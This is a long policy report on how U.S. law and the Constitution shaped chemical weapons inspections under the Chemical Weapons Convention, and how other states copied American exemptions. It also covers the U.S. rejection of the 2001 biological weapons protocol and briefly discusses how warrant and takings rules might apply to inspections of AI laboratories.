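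American officials did offer a remedy for the sample ban. They suggested buying the OPCW one or more of the mobile laboratories that the Pentagon had developed, for use in the United States and in suspect countries. Smithson thought this unlikely to work, because the OPCW's members would have to approve the equipment and several had already voted to weaken the instruments that inspectors carry. Other governments would also doubt an American laboratory's analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would doubt the results if a suspected cheat tested its own. This second objection seems right, though a laboratory in the United States that the OPCW accredited and supervised might meet most of it.

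### What has happened in practice

No country is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, and no President is publicly known to have used section 307. The Commerce Department confirmed in 2006 that no challenge inspection had taken place. For the years since, the evidence is mostly a lack of public reports. But a completed challenge inspection would be hard to hide, because the inspection report goes to every member.

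Governments have avoided challenge inspections even when they were willing to use force. On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack struck the Syrian town of Douma, and a week later a coalition led by the United States bombed sites it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Syria belonged to the treaty, so the coalition could have requested inspections of those sites instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that it should have, and questions the choice of one of the targets. Cuba has accused the United States of violating the treaty at its Guantánamo Bay base, but apparently never requested an inspection.

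The procedure's design probably explains some of this reluctance. An accuser has to show its evidence and then give the host days to prepare, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. A government that already trusts its own intelligence may not think the result is worth that risk.

Routine OPCW inspections gave Presidents more chances to use section 307, but no refusal has come to light. The annual reports to Congress that the Act requires would not necessarily reveal one. In them, the President must give the number of inspections in the United States, their cost, any inspectors he has barred and any signs of spying. He must also describe cases in which other countries disrupted or delayed inspections, but the Act does not expressly require him to report inspections he refused himself.

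In practice, inspectors in the United States have met pettier limits. Smithson, relying largely on anonymous interviews, describes a visit in 1997 or soon after when inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop, because it would not be approved equipment. At chemical weapons storage sites, officials wanted inspectors to tag only two munitions in each building, and settled on three. They also refused to let inspectors weigh the large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. Privately, they conceded that some of the contents had evaporated and that the containers had not all started equally full, so weighing them would have shown that the American declaration was wrong.

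## What does the Constitution require before a foreign inspector enters a private site?

Section 307 of the 1998 law lets the President turn chemical inspectors away. The owner of a private plant can also refuse them entry, at least until a judge issues a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The owner can also object under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, since a trade secret can count as property.

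A treaty does not override either amendment, because the Supreme Court has treated treaties as subject to the Bill of Rights since Reid v. Covert (1957). But both amendments protect private owners, so the government can still open its own arsenals and laboratories to any inspectors it chooses.

### Warrants without suspicion

The leading case on inspections began at a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked the firm's president, Bill Barlow, to let him into the employees' working area. The agency had chosen the firm through its selection process, not because of a complaint. Barlow asked to see a warrant and, when the inspector had none, refused to let him in.

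In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Barlow. The majority traced the Fourth Amendment partly to colonial merchants' anger at British officials who searched their premises at will, and concluded that the amendment protects businesses as well as homes.

But the Court also made the warrant easy to get. Police looking for evidence of a crime need probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing they will find it in that place. A safety inspector can get an administrative warrant by showing only that he chose the site under a reasonable plan with neutral criteria, such as how an industry's workers are spread across a region. He can get the warrant without telling the owner and then come back unannounced. The majority still thought the warrant worthwhile, because a judge checks the choice of site and the owner learns how far the search may go.

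Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the Constitution does not allow warrants without probable cause. He would have let the inspector in without a warrant. All eight justices who took part therefore accepted that the government may inspect a firm it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

The Court recognised an exception for closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms, where anyone entering the business expects close government oversight. Inspectors may not need a warrant in these industries. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court applied similar reasoning to stone quarries. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and declined to add hotels.

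The chemical industry probably does not qualify for the exception. A government arms control lawyer writing under the pseudonym John Adams discussed this in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Legal and Juridical Observations* (1996), an article for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association. He noted that even the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates chemical plants heavily, needs a warrant if an owner refuses entry. He also argued that because a challenge inspection can reach any site, the exception would have to cover "all of Industrial America", which he considered absurd.

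### A company that refuses entry

Congress wrote the *Barlow's* approach into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Suppose a Texas company makes phosgene, the OPCW selects its plant for a routine inspection, and the company does not want to let the inspectors in.

1. The OPCW notifies the State Department, which must authorise every inspection. Within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, the department sends the plant's owner and operator a written notice. It gives the type of inspection, the basis for choosing the plant, the dates and the inspectors' names.
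2. The government asks for consent. The company may refuse "for any reason or no reason". Even if the United States and the OPCW have already agreed how inspections of this plant will run, that agreement cannot limit the company's right to refuse.
3. The Commerce Department asks a federal judge for an administrative warrant, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* say it intends to do. Under section 305 of the Act, the government must submit a sworn statement. This has to show, among other things, that the plant is subject to reporting and routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it at random by the treaty's method, and that the visit will not push the year's national total for such plants above 20. The company normally has no part in the hearing. If the statement covers everything on the list, the judge must promptly issue the warrant.
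4. The warrant specifies the areas and documents the inspectors may examine and when they must start and finish. If the court papers contain trade secrets, the department asks the judge to seal them.
5. The inspectors return with their American escorts. If the company still refuses, it faces a civil penalty, which the 1998 text set at up to $25,000 for each day. Anyone who knowingly obstructs the inspection also risks a fine and up to a year in prison, and a federal court can order the company to comply.

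The Act punishes refusal of an inspection that it authorises, but it also lets the owner withhold consent, so the penalties presumably apply only after the government has a warrant. The company in Texas can delay the inspection, but it cannot stop it unless the government or the OPCW has broken the selection rules.

For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. It must give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that somebody has violated the Act. The notice to the owner must also include the accusing country's evidence or reasons. This is a much harder test, and Congress may have set it higher than the Constitution requires. Barlow's allows an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of a violation, and the Court said that probable cause "in the criminal law sense" was unnecessary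 for the safety inspections in that case. But a challenge inspection looks more like a criminal search, because it begins with an accusation and making chemical weapons is a serious crime.

The Act also forbids the government to require anyone to waive a constitutional right for the treaty's purposes in return for a contract or any other federal benefit. Otherwise, the government could easily have avoided the warrant requirement for much of the defence industry by making consent to inspections a condition of federal contracts.

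### When the government must pay for a secret

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take a trade secret for public use, but may require it to pay. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that required pesticide makers to give the EPA test data before selling a product. The agency could use one company's data to judge a competitor's application and publish much of the health and safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data and argued that the government was taking its property.

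The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had to pay for using or publishing them depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing explicit | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes |
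| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with later use and disclosure expressly allowed | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The Court would not block the disclosures even for the middle period, because the company could sue for compensation afterwards.

Under the Monsanto decision, the government is more likely to owe money when a secret gets out if it explicitly promised secrecy, and the chemical weapons law makes such promises. Monsanto also chose to apply for a licence, whereas a company facing a challenge inspection may have asked the government for nothing, which would give it a stronger claim than Monsanto had. But the company would first have to show a real loss. A secret may be worth little once it reaches a competitor, but it may keep all its commercial value if only a few inspectors see it and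 they tell no one.

The Act lets a company sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims over what OPCW inspectors did, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity, its usual protection against lawsuits. If the company makes a plausible initial case that an inspector took or disclosed its confidential business information without permission, the government has to disprove it. The company must give a year's notice before it sues, and during that year the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy.

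Congress also ordered sanctions of at least ten years against any inspector whose conduct leads to such a judgment. If his home country directed him and refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue it. Officials who deliberately leak protected information can go to prison for up to five years. This penalty formally applies to OPCW staff too, but Adams points out that inspectors' diplomatic immunity would make prosecution difficult. The promise of compensation is therefore more useful to a company than the threat of prison, though it may be hard to put a price on a manufacturing process that a foreign competitor has already copied.

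### What Bond decided

The best-known constitutional case about this statute arose from a criminal prosecution, not an inspection. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her close friend pregnant. She repeatedly spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The charge seemed to fit the text because the statute broadly defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

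In Bond v. United States (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not said clearly enough that it meant the Act to reach purely local crimes, which the states normally punish. This let them avoid deciding whether Congress may carry out a treaty by passing a law it would otherwise lack the power to pass. The Court had held in Missouri v. Holland (1920) that it may. The other three justices thought that the Act did cover Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent.

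The decision did not change the inspection rules. Even if the Court someday overruled Holland, Congress could probably still require inspections of chemical plants under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Bond may matter slightly in a challenge inspection, because the judge needs evidence of a violation of the Act. After Bond, evidence that somebody at the site had misused a household chemical would not be enough.

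### Does the Constitution forbid intrusive inspections?

*Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) called the Chemical Weapons Convention "constitutionally infirm". It argued that the Justice Department would probably be unable to meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements for a challenge inspection, and that neither administrative warrants nor the exception for closely regulated industries would solve the problem. It also objected to a ban on injunctions that would have kept judges from stopping an unconstitutional inspection.

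Hersey and Ventura were writing about a bill introduced in April 1997. The final Act has no ban on injunctions, and anyone subject to a search can challenge the law's constitutionality in court. The Act also requires probable cause before inspectors can enter a private site on a challenge inspection without the owner's consent. If the judge finds the evidence too weak, the inspectors cannot enter, so they do not violate the owner's rights. Hersey and Ventura's argument therefore works better as a warning that some inspections will fail than as proof that the treaty is unconstitutional.

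Other scholars were already more optimistic. Adams writes that Edward Tanzman, Barry Kellman and John Yoo concluded that the United States could require a warrant without breaking the treaty, because the treaty allows for each member's constitutional rules. Adams considered the remaining difficulties serious but "ultimately surmountable".

He also objected under the Appointments Clause, which governs how officers of the United States are appointed. He argued that foreign inspectors who choose which American sites to search, and then search them, are using federal power without answering to any American official. He thought a mandatory warrant might meet this objection. The objection is now much weaker, because the Act requires a warrant when an owner refuses entry and the State Department has to authorise every inspection.

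Warrants seem to solve nearly all of the problem for routine inspections, but a difficulty remains when one country accuses a private American company on thin evidence. For example, a foreign government might suspect a small drug company in New Jersey of making nerve agent. Its evidence might be an intercepted phone call, and it might refuse to reveal how it got the recording. If the request was not frivolous or abusive, the OPCW's Executive Council would let it go ahead, but an American judge could still find no probable cause. The company could then lawfully keep the inspectors out, even though the inspection was valid under the treaty.

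The United States would still have to satisfy the accuser by other means, perhaps with shipping records or an interview with a former employee. The inspectors could also take air and soil samples outside the boundary, and a suspicious result might supply the missing probable cause. If the samples were clean and the company still refused entry, the accuser would probably remain unconvinced.

A reluctant administration could also exploit this procedure. Under the Act, the government "may" seek a warrant when an owner refuses, and it is normally the only party before the judge, so nobody represents the OPCW or the accusing country. Officials who disliked an inspection could present a weak case, or none, and blame the Constitution for the result, without the President having to invoke section 307.

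### Applying the rules to AI companies

No court is known to have ruled on whether international inspectors may enter an AI laboratory. The closest litigation concerns laws that make AI companies publish information. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but considers the case worth following because it previews arguments companies could use against other rules.

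On 4 March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, quotes the ruling. The judge accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI's claim was unlikely to succeed because it was too general. xAI had appealed by June.

A more specific claim, that an inspection takes trade secrets without compensation, might do better. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) writes that AI companies depend heavily on trade secrecy because other legal protections often do not fit. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, come from a mathematical process without the human author that copyright requires. Musser found one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. It involved a Massachusetts law that would have made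 tobacco companies disclose their formulas and offered them no compensation.

Musser recommends that lawmakers provide a way to claim compensation and avoid promising secrecy for information they may later want to publish. A compensation process would suit international inspections well, and the chemical weapons law already has one. Avoiding promises of secrecy would not suit them, because a company is unlikely to show foreign officials its model weights unless they promise to keep them secret. Lawmakers would have to include that promise in an inspection law and accept the consequences if it is broken.

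AI companies lack the long history of close supervision required for the Fourth Amendment's warrant exception for regulated industries, so their owners could probably insist on a warrant. Congress could authorise administrative warrants, as it did for chemical weapons inspections, and use a neutral method to choose which laboratories above a certain amount of computing power to inspect.

AI inspections might also expose other people's data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, finds that proposals to oversee the computing used to train large models raise serious constitutional concerns where officials would need access to users' encrypted data. A chemical plant's owner can consent to an inspection of his own tanks and records, but a data centre operator may not be able to consent on behalf of every customer whose files it stores.

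## Did American delays and exemptions weaken the chemical treaty elsewhere?

The United States had the world's largest chemical industry, but for its first eighteen months in the Chemical Weapons Convention it had no law to compel chemical companies to report their production or admit inspectors. Because of further delays in Washington, OPCW inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until three years after the country joined the treaty.

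The American delay angered other members of the treaty and left their companies with a larger share of the inspections, but it ended in 2000. Critics expected the exemptions in the Act to do more lasting harm because other countries would copy them. India did enact similar exemptions, but the evidence that other countries did is much weaker.

### Three years without an industry declaration

The treaty gives a new member 30 days to submit its first declaration. The United States declared its chemical weapons sites and opened them to inspectors, but left out the private plants that make, use or trade in the chemicals on the treaty's lists. The country was in "technical non-compliance" until April 2000, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hersh and colleagues, 2001), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute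 (SIPRI). Smithson called the similar phrase "technical violation" a euphemism for breaking a binding obligation.

Congress and the executive branch each caused about half of the delay. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Smithson, 1998) explains that both chambers passed implementing legislation in 1997, but the House attached a rider that the Senate did not vote on before the recess. After the Act became law in October 1998, agencies argued about which would be in charge until President Clinton settled the matter with an executive order in June 1999. On 30 December 1999, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration published the rules that companies needed.

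The declaration finally reached The Hague in spring 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which compiled it, dates its arrival to March, SIPRI to April, and the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001), to early May. It may have arrived in parts. Inspectors completed their first visit to an American commercial plant that May.

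By mid-June 1999 the OPCW had carried out 120 inspections at commercial plants, none of them American. Tucker writes that the European Union bore most of the burden. Hosting inspectors takes staff time and money, so European firms had expenses that their American competitors avoided. In 2006 the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security made the same complaint about other countries, writing that late declarations put compliant members "at a competitive disadvantage" because only their plants were available for inspection.

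It is less clear whether any government turned inspectors away in protest. Smithson reports that Italy, China, France and Germany, among others, threatened in the OPCW's Executive Council to stop inspections until the United States declared its industry. Tucker says that the European states "finally rebelled in 1999" and refused to accept more inspections. Both could be right, since Smithson's account ends in mid-1999 and the refusals may have come later. But Tucker does not say which countries refused or how many inspections they blocked, and SIPRI does not break down its inspection totals by country.

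The delay also gave other late countries an excuse. According to Tucker, Iran was "only too happy to hide behind the U.S. example". But in late 1997 roughly 30 of the treaty's 100 or so members had not filed their first declarations, and many of them had never had to prepare one before. By May 2000 the OPCW had received every outstanding initial declaration, so the American example did not stop other members from eventually filing.

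The United States was also slow to pay. In the summer of 1997 it and Japan were withholding funds, and José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, warned that he would soon have to halt inspections. In February 2001 he also warned that industry inspections might fall from 140 a year to 25. By then the United States was a minor part of the problem. It owed nearly $1.7 million for inspections on its territory, against an annual OPCW budget of about $55 million, and two-thirds of members were behind on their dues.

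### How American officials treated the inspectors

The United States opened its military sites to inspectors from the start, but the escorts were difficult. Besides the disputes over adapters, tags and weighing, they once turned back equipment because the label on its sealing tape did not match the name on the approved list. Smithson reports that inspectors graded their hosts' cooperation as excellent, very good or good, and that they consistently gave the United States the lowest of these grades.

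The officials limited tags because they assumed that inspectors would sample every munition they tagged, and sampling nerve agent is slow, expensive and dangerous enough to hold up destruction. But the treaty also lets inspectors use tags just to keep track of weapons until they are destroyed. Even when a storage building held munitions filled with two different agents, officials allowed only three tags, though Smithson thought at least six were needed.

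The American safety argument against weighing the large containers was weaker, since companies routinely weigh the same type of container when it holds chlorine. Inspectors had to estimate the contents with ultrasound instead. A country could defeat this method by draining some of the agent and replacing it with water. Smithson did not suspect the United States of doing so, since American law already required the Army to destroy the whole stockpile, but she worried that a country with something to hide would ask for the same treatment.

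Smithson, whose sources were mostly anonymous, wanted American policy to change, but she also reported that both sides admitted mistakes and that the Americans became more helpful, even lending inspectors some equipment. But Smithson (2002) told a Senate subcommittee that escorts at some military sites were still refusing to let inspectors use approved weighing equipment.

The disputes spread to commercial plants once those opened to inspectors in 2000. Tucker writes that U.S. officials drew the boundaries of plants so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. The officials held that inspectors had to name a specific concern before seeing the rest of a site. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but the government was not. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same firms repeatedly.

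In a February 2006 review, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged "several instances of interpretational differences" in the first eighteen months, including over how much access the treaty required, but said the two sides had since resolved them. American hosts began offering inspectors a tour of the whole site, and the bureau issued guidance on where a plant begins and ends. The bureau also said inspectors had become better at explaining why they wanted to see something. Its claim that the dispute is over is not conclusive, since it was a party to the dispute, but the changes it lists do address what Tucker described.

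### Did other countries copy the exemptions?

India is the strongest example of a country where the American exemptions may have weakened the treaty. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* includes a power to refuse inspections and a ban on sending samples abroad. It was enacted less than two years after Congress adopted the American versions of these provisions.

| | United States, 1998 | India, 2000 |
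|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse an inspection | The President | The central government |
| Which sites | Any facility | Chemical weapons production facilities |
| Whose judgment, and of what | The President determines that it "may pose a threat" | The government considers it "against the interest" of India |
| Interests protected | National security | National security or economic interests |
| Samples | No transfer to laboratories abroad | No analysis in laboratories abroad |

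The Indian refusal power covers fewer places than the American one. In the Government of India's official text, section 4 covers only inspections of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility", and another section expressly allows challenge inspections of any site. On a literal reading, India could use section 4 to keep inspectors out of an undeclared factory only by admitting that the factory had made chemical weapons. But the Indian law allows refusal on broader grounds, because it includes harm to economic interests, which a government can claim about almost any inspection. The American law has no such ground.

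The record of the lower house's debate on 16 August 2000, the Lok Sabha's *Discussion on the Chemical Weapons Convention Bill, 2000* (2000), does not show that India took the idea for its refusal clause from the United States. Members adopted the clause without discussing it, and nobody in the general debate mentioned the American refusal power or sample ban. One member, Rupchand Pal, remarked in passing that the government would not allow inspections that touched on national security, but he did not connect this with the United States.

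Indian politicians were watching the US Congress. Mani Shankar Aiyar, who opened the debate on India's chemical weapons bill for the opposition, said the government had deliberately held the bill back until the United States ratified the treaty. G.M. Banatwalla cited the Senate's power to add reservations when he argued that Parliament should approve any future amendments. Other members praised the treaty because it treated all countries alike, unlike the nuclear treaties India had refused to join. A government that cares about equal treatment has an obvious motive to give itself whatever exemptions the United States has. However, Rediff's *Parliament passes bill banning chemical weapons* (2000) reported that some members thought the bill was a favour to Washington because the prime minister was about to visit.

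India probably borrowed the two exemptions from the United States. Neither is in the treaty, and India is unlikely to have invented the same pair independently so soon afterwards. The evidence is still circumstantial, and India added the economic ground itself.

India's conduct has been better than its statute suggests. Its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the office that deals with the OPCW, reports that the country completed its weapons-related inspections on time. The statute also makes it an offence to obstruct an inspector, and there is no publicly known use of section 4.

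The evidence on Russia concerns its behaviour rather than its laws. Smithson reports that Russia and South Korea repeated "virtually word for word" the American reasons for limiting tags, sampling and analysis at their own weapons sites. She adds that India objected to weighing equipment after its officials on the Executive Council saw an American agreement that ruled out weighing the large containers. If her sources were right, these countries copied the United States within about two years. Tucker wrote in 2001 that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the exemptions in the American Act. India had done so by then, but neither Tucker nor Smithson identifies a Russian law containing either exemption.

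The remaining evidence consists of threats and predictions. Two governments, which Smithson does not name, told Bustani that they would copy the sample ban. India may have been one of them. Russian and Chinese officials told Smithson privately that they "would not hesitate to cite" the American exemptions to keep inspectors away. These statements are stronger evidence than a senator's guess about what China might do, because they come from the governments concerned. But telling an American critic of the exemptions was also an easy way to put pressure on Washington. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service was still writing that the provisions "may" give other nations an excuse.

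Smithson had warned that other countries would consider adopting the American 80% threshold for chemical mixtures, but in May 2000 the OPCW's members agreed on 30% instead, according to Zanders and colleagues.

Other governments also weakened inspections independently of the United States. Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule that inspectors must let their hosts copy their notebooks before leaving. The OPCW's lawyers advised that this would violate the inspectors' immunity, but the Executive Council went ahead. The members took the first decision on the matter in May 1997, before inspectors had visited any American site, so American conduct during inspections cannot have been the cause. Later, China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a country must exhaust all other forms of consultation before it requests a challenge inspection, a requirement that appears in neither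 the treaty nor the American Act.

Many governments wanted to limit inspections for their own reasons, and the United States made it easier for them. It also weakened its own standing to criticize them, since American diplomats could hardly object to India's sample ban. It is hard to know how much stricter other countries would have been if the United States had set a better example.

### Inspections since 2000

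The OPCW's inspections of American industry soon became routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security hosted 67 in the first six years, and companies reported an average cost of about $24,000, less than half what the bureau had expected. By late 2008 the total had reached 100, roughly one a month. If that pace has held, the total is now around 300. Inspections continue, as the bureau's current guidance gives companies until 14 December 2026 to report that their output has fallen too low for an inspection.

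In its 2006 review, the bureau mentions no refusals and says it demonstrated American compliance at every plant inspected. The sample ban had not yet made any difference at these plants. Inspectors had taken samples at commercial sites only twice worldwide, both times at the host's request and neither time in the United States.

The wider inspection system also kept growing. By its fourteenth year, the OPCW had inspected more than 1,100 industrial sites in 81 countries, according to Walker. The system therefore avoided the collapse that some critics of the American exemptions feared, though the inspections may not have been as thorough as the negotiators intended.

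Conditions at American weapons depots seem to have improved a great deal since the arguments over tags. The Garrard Central Record, a local newspaper, reported in *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success* that inspectors spent three days at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky in April 2021 and accounted for every chemical weapon stored there.

The United States was late to finish destroying its chemical weapons. By April 2000 it had destroyed about 15% of its most dangerous stocks, when the treaty required only 1%. But it missed the 2007 deadline for destroying them all, and then the extended deadline of 2012. Koplow (2013) counts this as a failure to meet a legal obligation, and says the same of Russia. The Arms Control Association (2021) noted that every other country that had declared a stockpile had by then destroyed it. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons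 in July 2023, at Blue Grass.

The delay in destroying the chemical weapons was longer than the one over the industry declaration, but resistance to inspectors had little to do with it. Many people who lived near the depots opposed burning the weapons, and Congress required the Pentagon to look for other methods. OPCW inspectors were stationed at the destruction plants whenever the plants operated.

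## Why did the United States reject the biological weapons protocol in 2001?

Fourteen months after OPCW inspectors first visited an American commercial plant, the United States rejected a similar inspection system for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors, and its members had been negotiating a protocol since 1995. On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, "even with changes".

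Mahley was right that biological work is much harder to check than chemical work, and the protocol would probably have caught few cheats. But American officials had known this since before the talks began, and they had spent six years weakening the draft before calling it too weak.

### What the draft would have required

In March 2001, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who chaired the talks, produced a 218-page compromise draft. It replaced the negotiators' 343-page text, which was full of rival wordings in brackets, and would have created a biological counterpart to the OPCW.

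Zanders and colleagues set out the system in the SIPRI yearbook for 2002. Each member would first have described its past weapons and defence programmes. Every year after that, it would have declared:

- its biodefence work, meaning research on protection against germ weapons
- its high-containment laboratories
- its work with listed germs and toxins
- certain production plants, such as vaccine factories

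Inspectors would have picked declared sites at random for "transparency visits", a mild form of routine inspection. They could have made up to 120 a year worldwide, and no more than seven in any one country. Other visits would have cleared up doubts about a declaration or helped a member that asked for advice.

The draft called its version of a challenge inspection an investigation. A member could have asked for one at a particular facility, or in the field after a suspected attack or a strange outbreak of disease. The new organisation's council would have voted on each request, but negotiators never fully settled the voting rules or how much access the inspectors would get.

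American negotiators had won many concessions before the United States rejected the protocol. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired the biological weapons group of the Federation of American Scientists and wanted the protocol, lists them in *Allergic Reaction*, an article published shortly before Mahley's speech. Inspectors could take no samples on a transparency visit, and the host would decide what they saw. Many biodefence sites and most drug plants would not have to be declared. Washington even got the stated purpose of the visits changed from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations", which an inspector could do without learning very much.

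### Would it have caught anyone?

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not expose violators. In his speech, which the State Department published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that their number and locations kept changing. Members would declare only a fraction of such facilities, and inspectors would visit only a random few of those declared. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to cheat, because those countries have most of the biotechnology.

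He thought the chemical treaty was the wrong model for the biological protocol. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and for economic reasons there are few of them. Inspectors can visit them all, and an undeclared plant is suspicious for that reason alone. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work.

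Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had made the same case to Congress two weeks earlier, in a hearing published as *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (House Committee on Government Reform, 2002). A useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, he said, but a comparable biological one takes pounds, and the equipment fits in a small space inside an ordinary building. A complete list of capable sites would have to include breweries and yogurt makers. The BWC also permits work with dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what the work was for. A country that was cheating could clean up a site before inspectors arrived or use one it had not declared.

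James Leonard, who had helped negotiate the BWC, answered Lacey at the hearing. He accepted that biology was much harder to check and that the draft could not give high confidence of catching anyone, but said inspectors also have to judge intent in nuclear and chemical work, and manage reasonably well. He told the committee that a government hiding a germ programme could never be sure that its cleaners had removed every trace or that no scientist would defect. When UN inspectors in Iraq asked why the country had bought so much material for growing microbes, the Iraqis replied that somebody had added a zero to the order by mistake.

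The Iraqi example doesn't prove much about the protocol. Inspectors in Iraq had sweeping powers over a country that had just lost a war, and inspectors under the draft protocol would have had no similar powers.

Rosenberg makes a better argument, taken from Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, that visits would be useful even if inspectors never found anything. A commercial plant is the ideal cover for a biological weapons programme because it can buy equipment openly. If the government has to declare the plant and inspectors might visit, the programme must move somewhere secret, which makes it harder to run and gives spies more to notice.

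She also points out that nobody had promised the protocol would catch violators. In September 2000 Mahley told Congress that the United States had never expected it to make the BWC verifiable. The United States wanted more openness, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". Lacey confirmed at the House hearing that this had been American policy since 1992. So in July 2001 Mahley was partly criticizing the protocol for failing to do something his own government had never expected of it.

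The technical point is correct, and the protocol's supporters largely accepted it. But the protocol might still have deterred some cheating, and Lacey himself said that challenge inspections could generally help to do so. It is hard to say how much deterrence the visits would have added. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the talks, and they all concluded that such visits would be effective and could protect confidential information. But the hosts were presumably not hiding weapons, and most of the governments that ran the trials were American allies, which wanted a protocol.

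Rosenberg calls the complaint that the protocol was too weak disingenuous, because the United States had demanded many of the loopholes. She has a point, but Mahley said his government had also studied the most intrusive visits physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information. He published no evidence for this. Some independent American experts also disliked the draft, but for a different reason. Smithson, who had criticized the American limits on chemical inspections, concluded in May 2001 that the visits were too gentle to produce clear results. An ambiguous report might harm a company more than a thorough inspection would.

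### Biodefence and business secrets

The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and Mahley argued that it therefore had the most to lose. He warned in his prepared testimony that declarations could give an enemy "a roadmap to exploit our vulnerabilities" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001).

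When a congressman pressed him, he explained the danger of the declarations. One would identify a laboratory as a biodefence site, and another would report that it worked with certain listed germs. Anyone who combined the two would know which germs the United States was preparing for, and could choose one not among them.

Leonard replied that nothing in the draft would hinder the development of American defences. That is true, but Mahley was worried about what an enemy would learn from the declarations. A stronger reply is that the draft already exempted some biodefence sites, and that the United States had for years described its biodefence work to other members in a voluntary annual exchange. When asked for other examples of the danger, Mahley could think of none on the spot but offered to look for some. He also told the committee that a country could not exempt all its biodefence sites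 and expect anyone to call it transparent.

Mahley's argument is still serious, because any exemption that protects an American laboratory also protects an Iranian one. He told the delegates in Geneva that the draft's exemptions already left room for cheaters to hide, while declarations complete enough to close the gaps would expose too much. A narrower fix, such as keeping the lists of germs out of the declarations, might have dealt with the danger he described to Congress, but he did not propose one in his speech.

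Mahley's argument about business secrets was weaker. Drug companies worried about visits, and he said a competitor could learn a lot from a plant's capacity or layout. But in September 2000 he had told Congress that chemical inspections showed confidential information could be protected, and that he was confident it could be protected equally well in biology. The draft protocol was also less intrusive than the chemical treaty, which allows sampling on routine inspections.

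Mahley also feared false accusations, which a company might be able to refute only by revealing its secrets. Lacey saw no value in the protocol for verification, but told the House that its safeguards would protect the United States from frivolous inspections. A hostile government could also make accusations without a protocol, as Cuba did in 1997 when it accused the United States of attacking it with a crop pest. American officials had to answer the charge before a special meeting of the BWC's members.

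### Export controls and the Senate

The United States belongs to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate limits on exports useful for making chemical or biological weapons. Iran and several other developing countries considered the group discriminatory and wanted it abolished. Mahley quoted a delegate who had demanded that same week that such arrangements "be dissolved" once the protocol took effect.

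Rosenberg notes that the draft protocol's article on exports contained only guidelines, which each member could apply as it saw fit. Mahley conceded to the House that four of the article's five parts largely reflected Western views and that the United States could probably support them. He objected to the last part, under which a later conference would consider banning exports of biological materials to countries outside the protocol and could adopt the ban by a two-thirds vote. Leonard agreed that negotiators should fix this, and thought such changes were minor and attainable.

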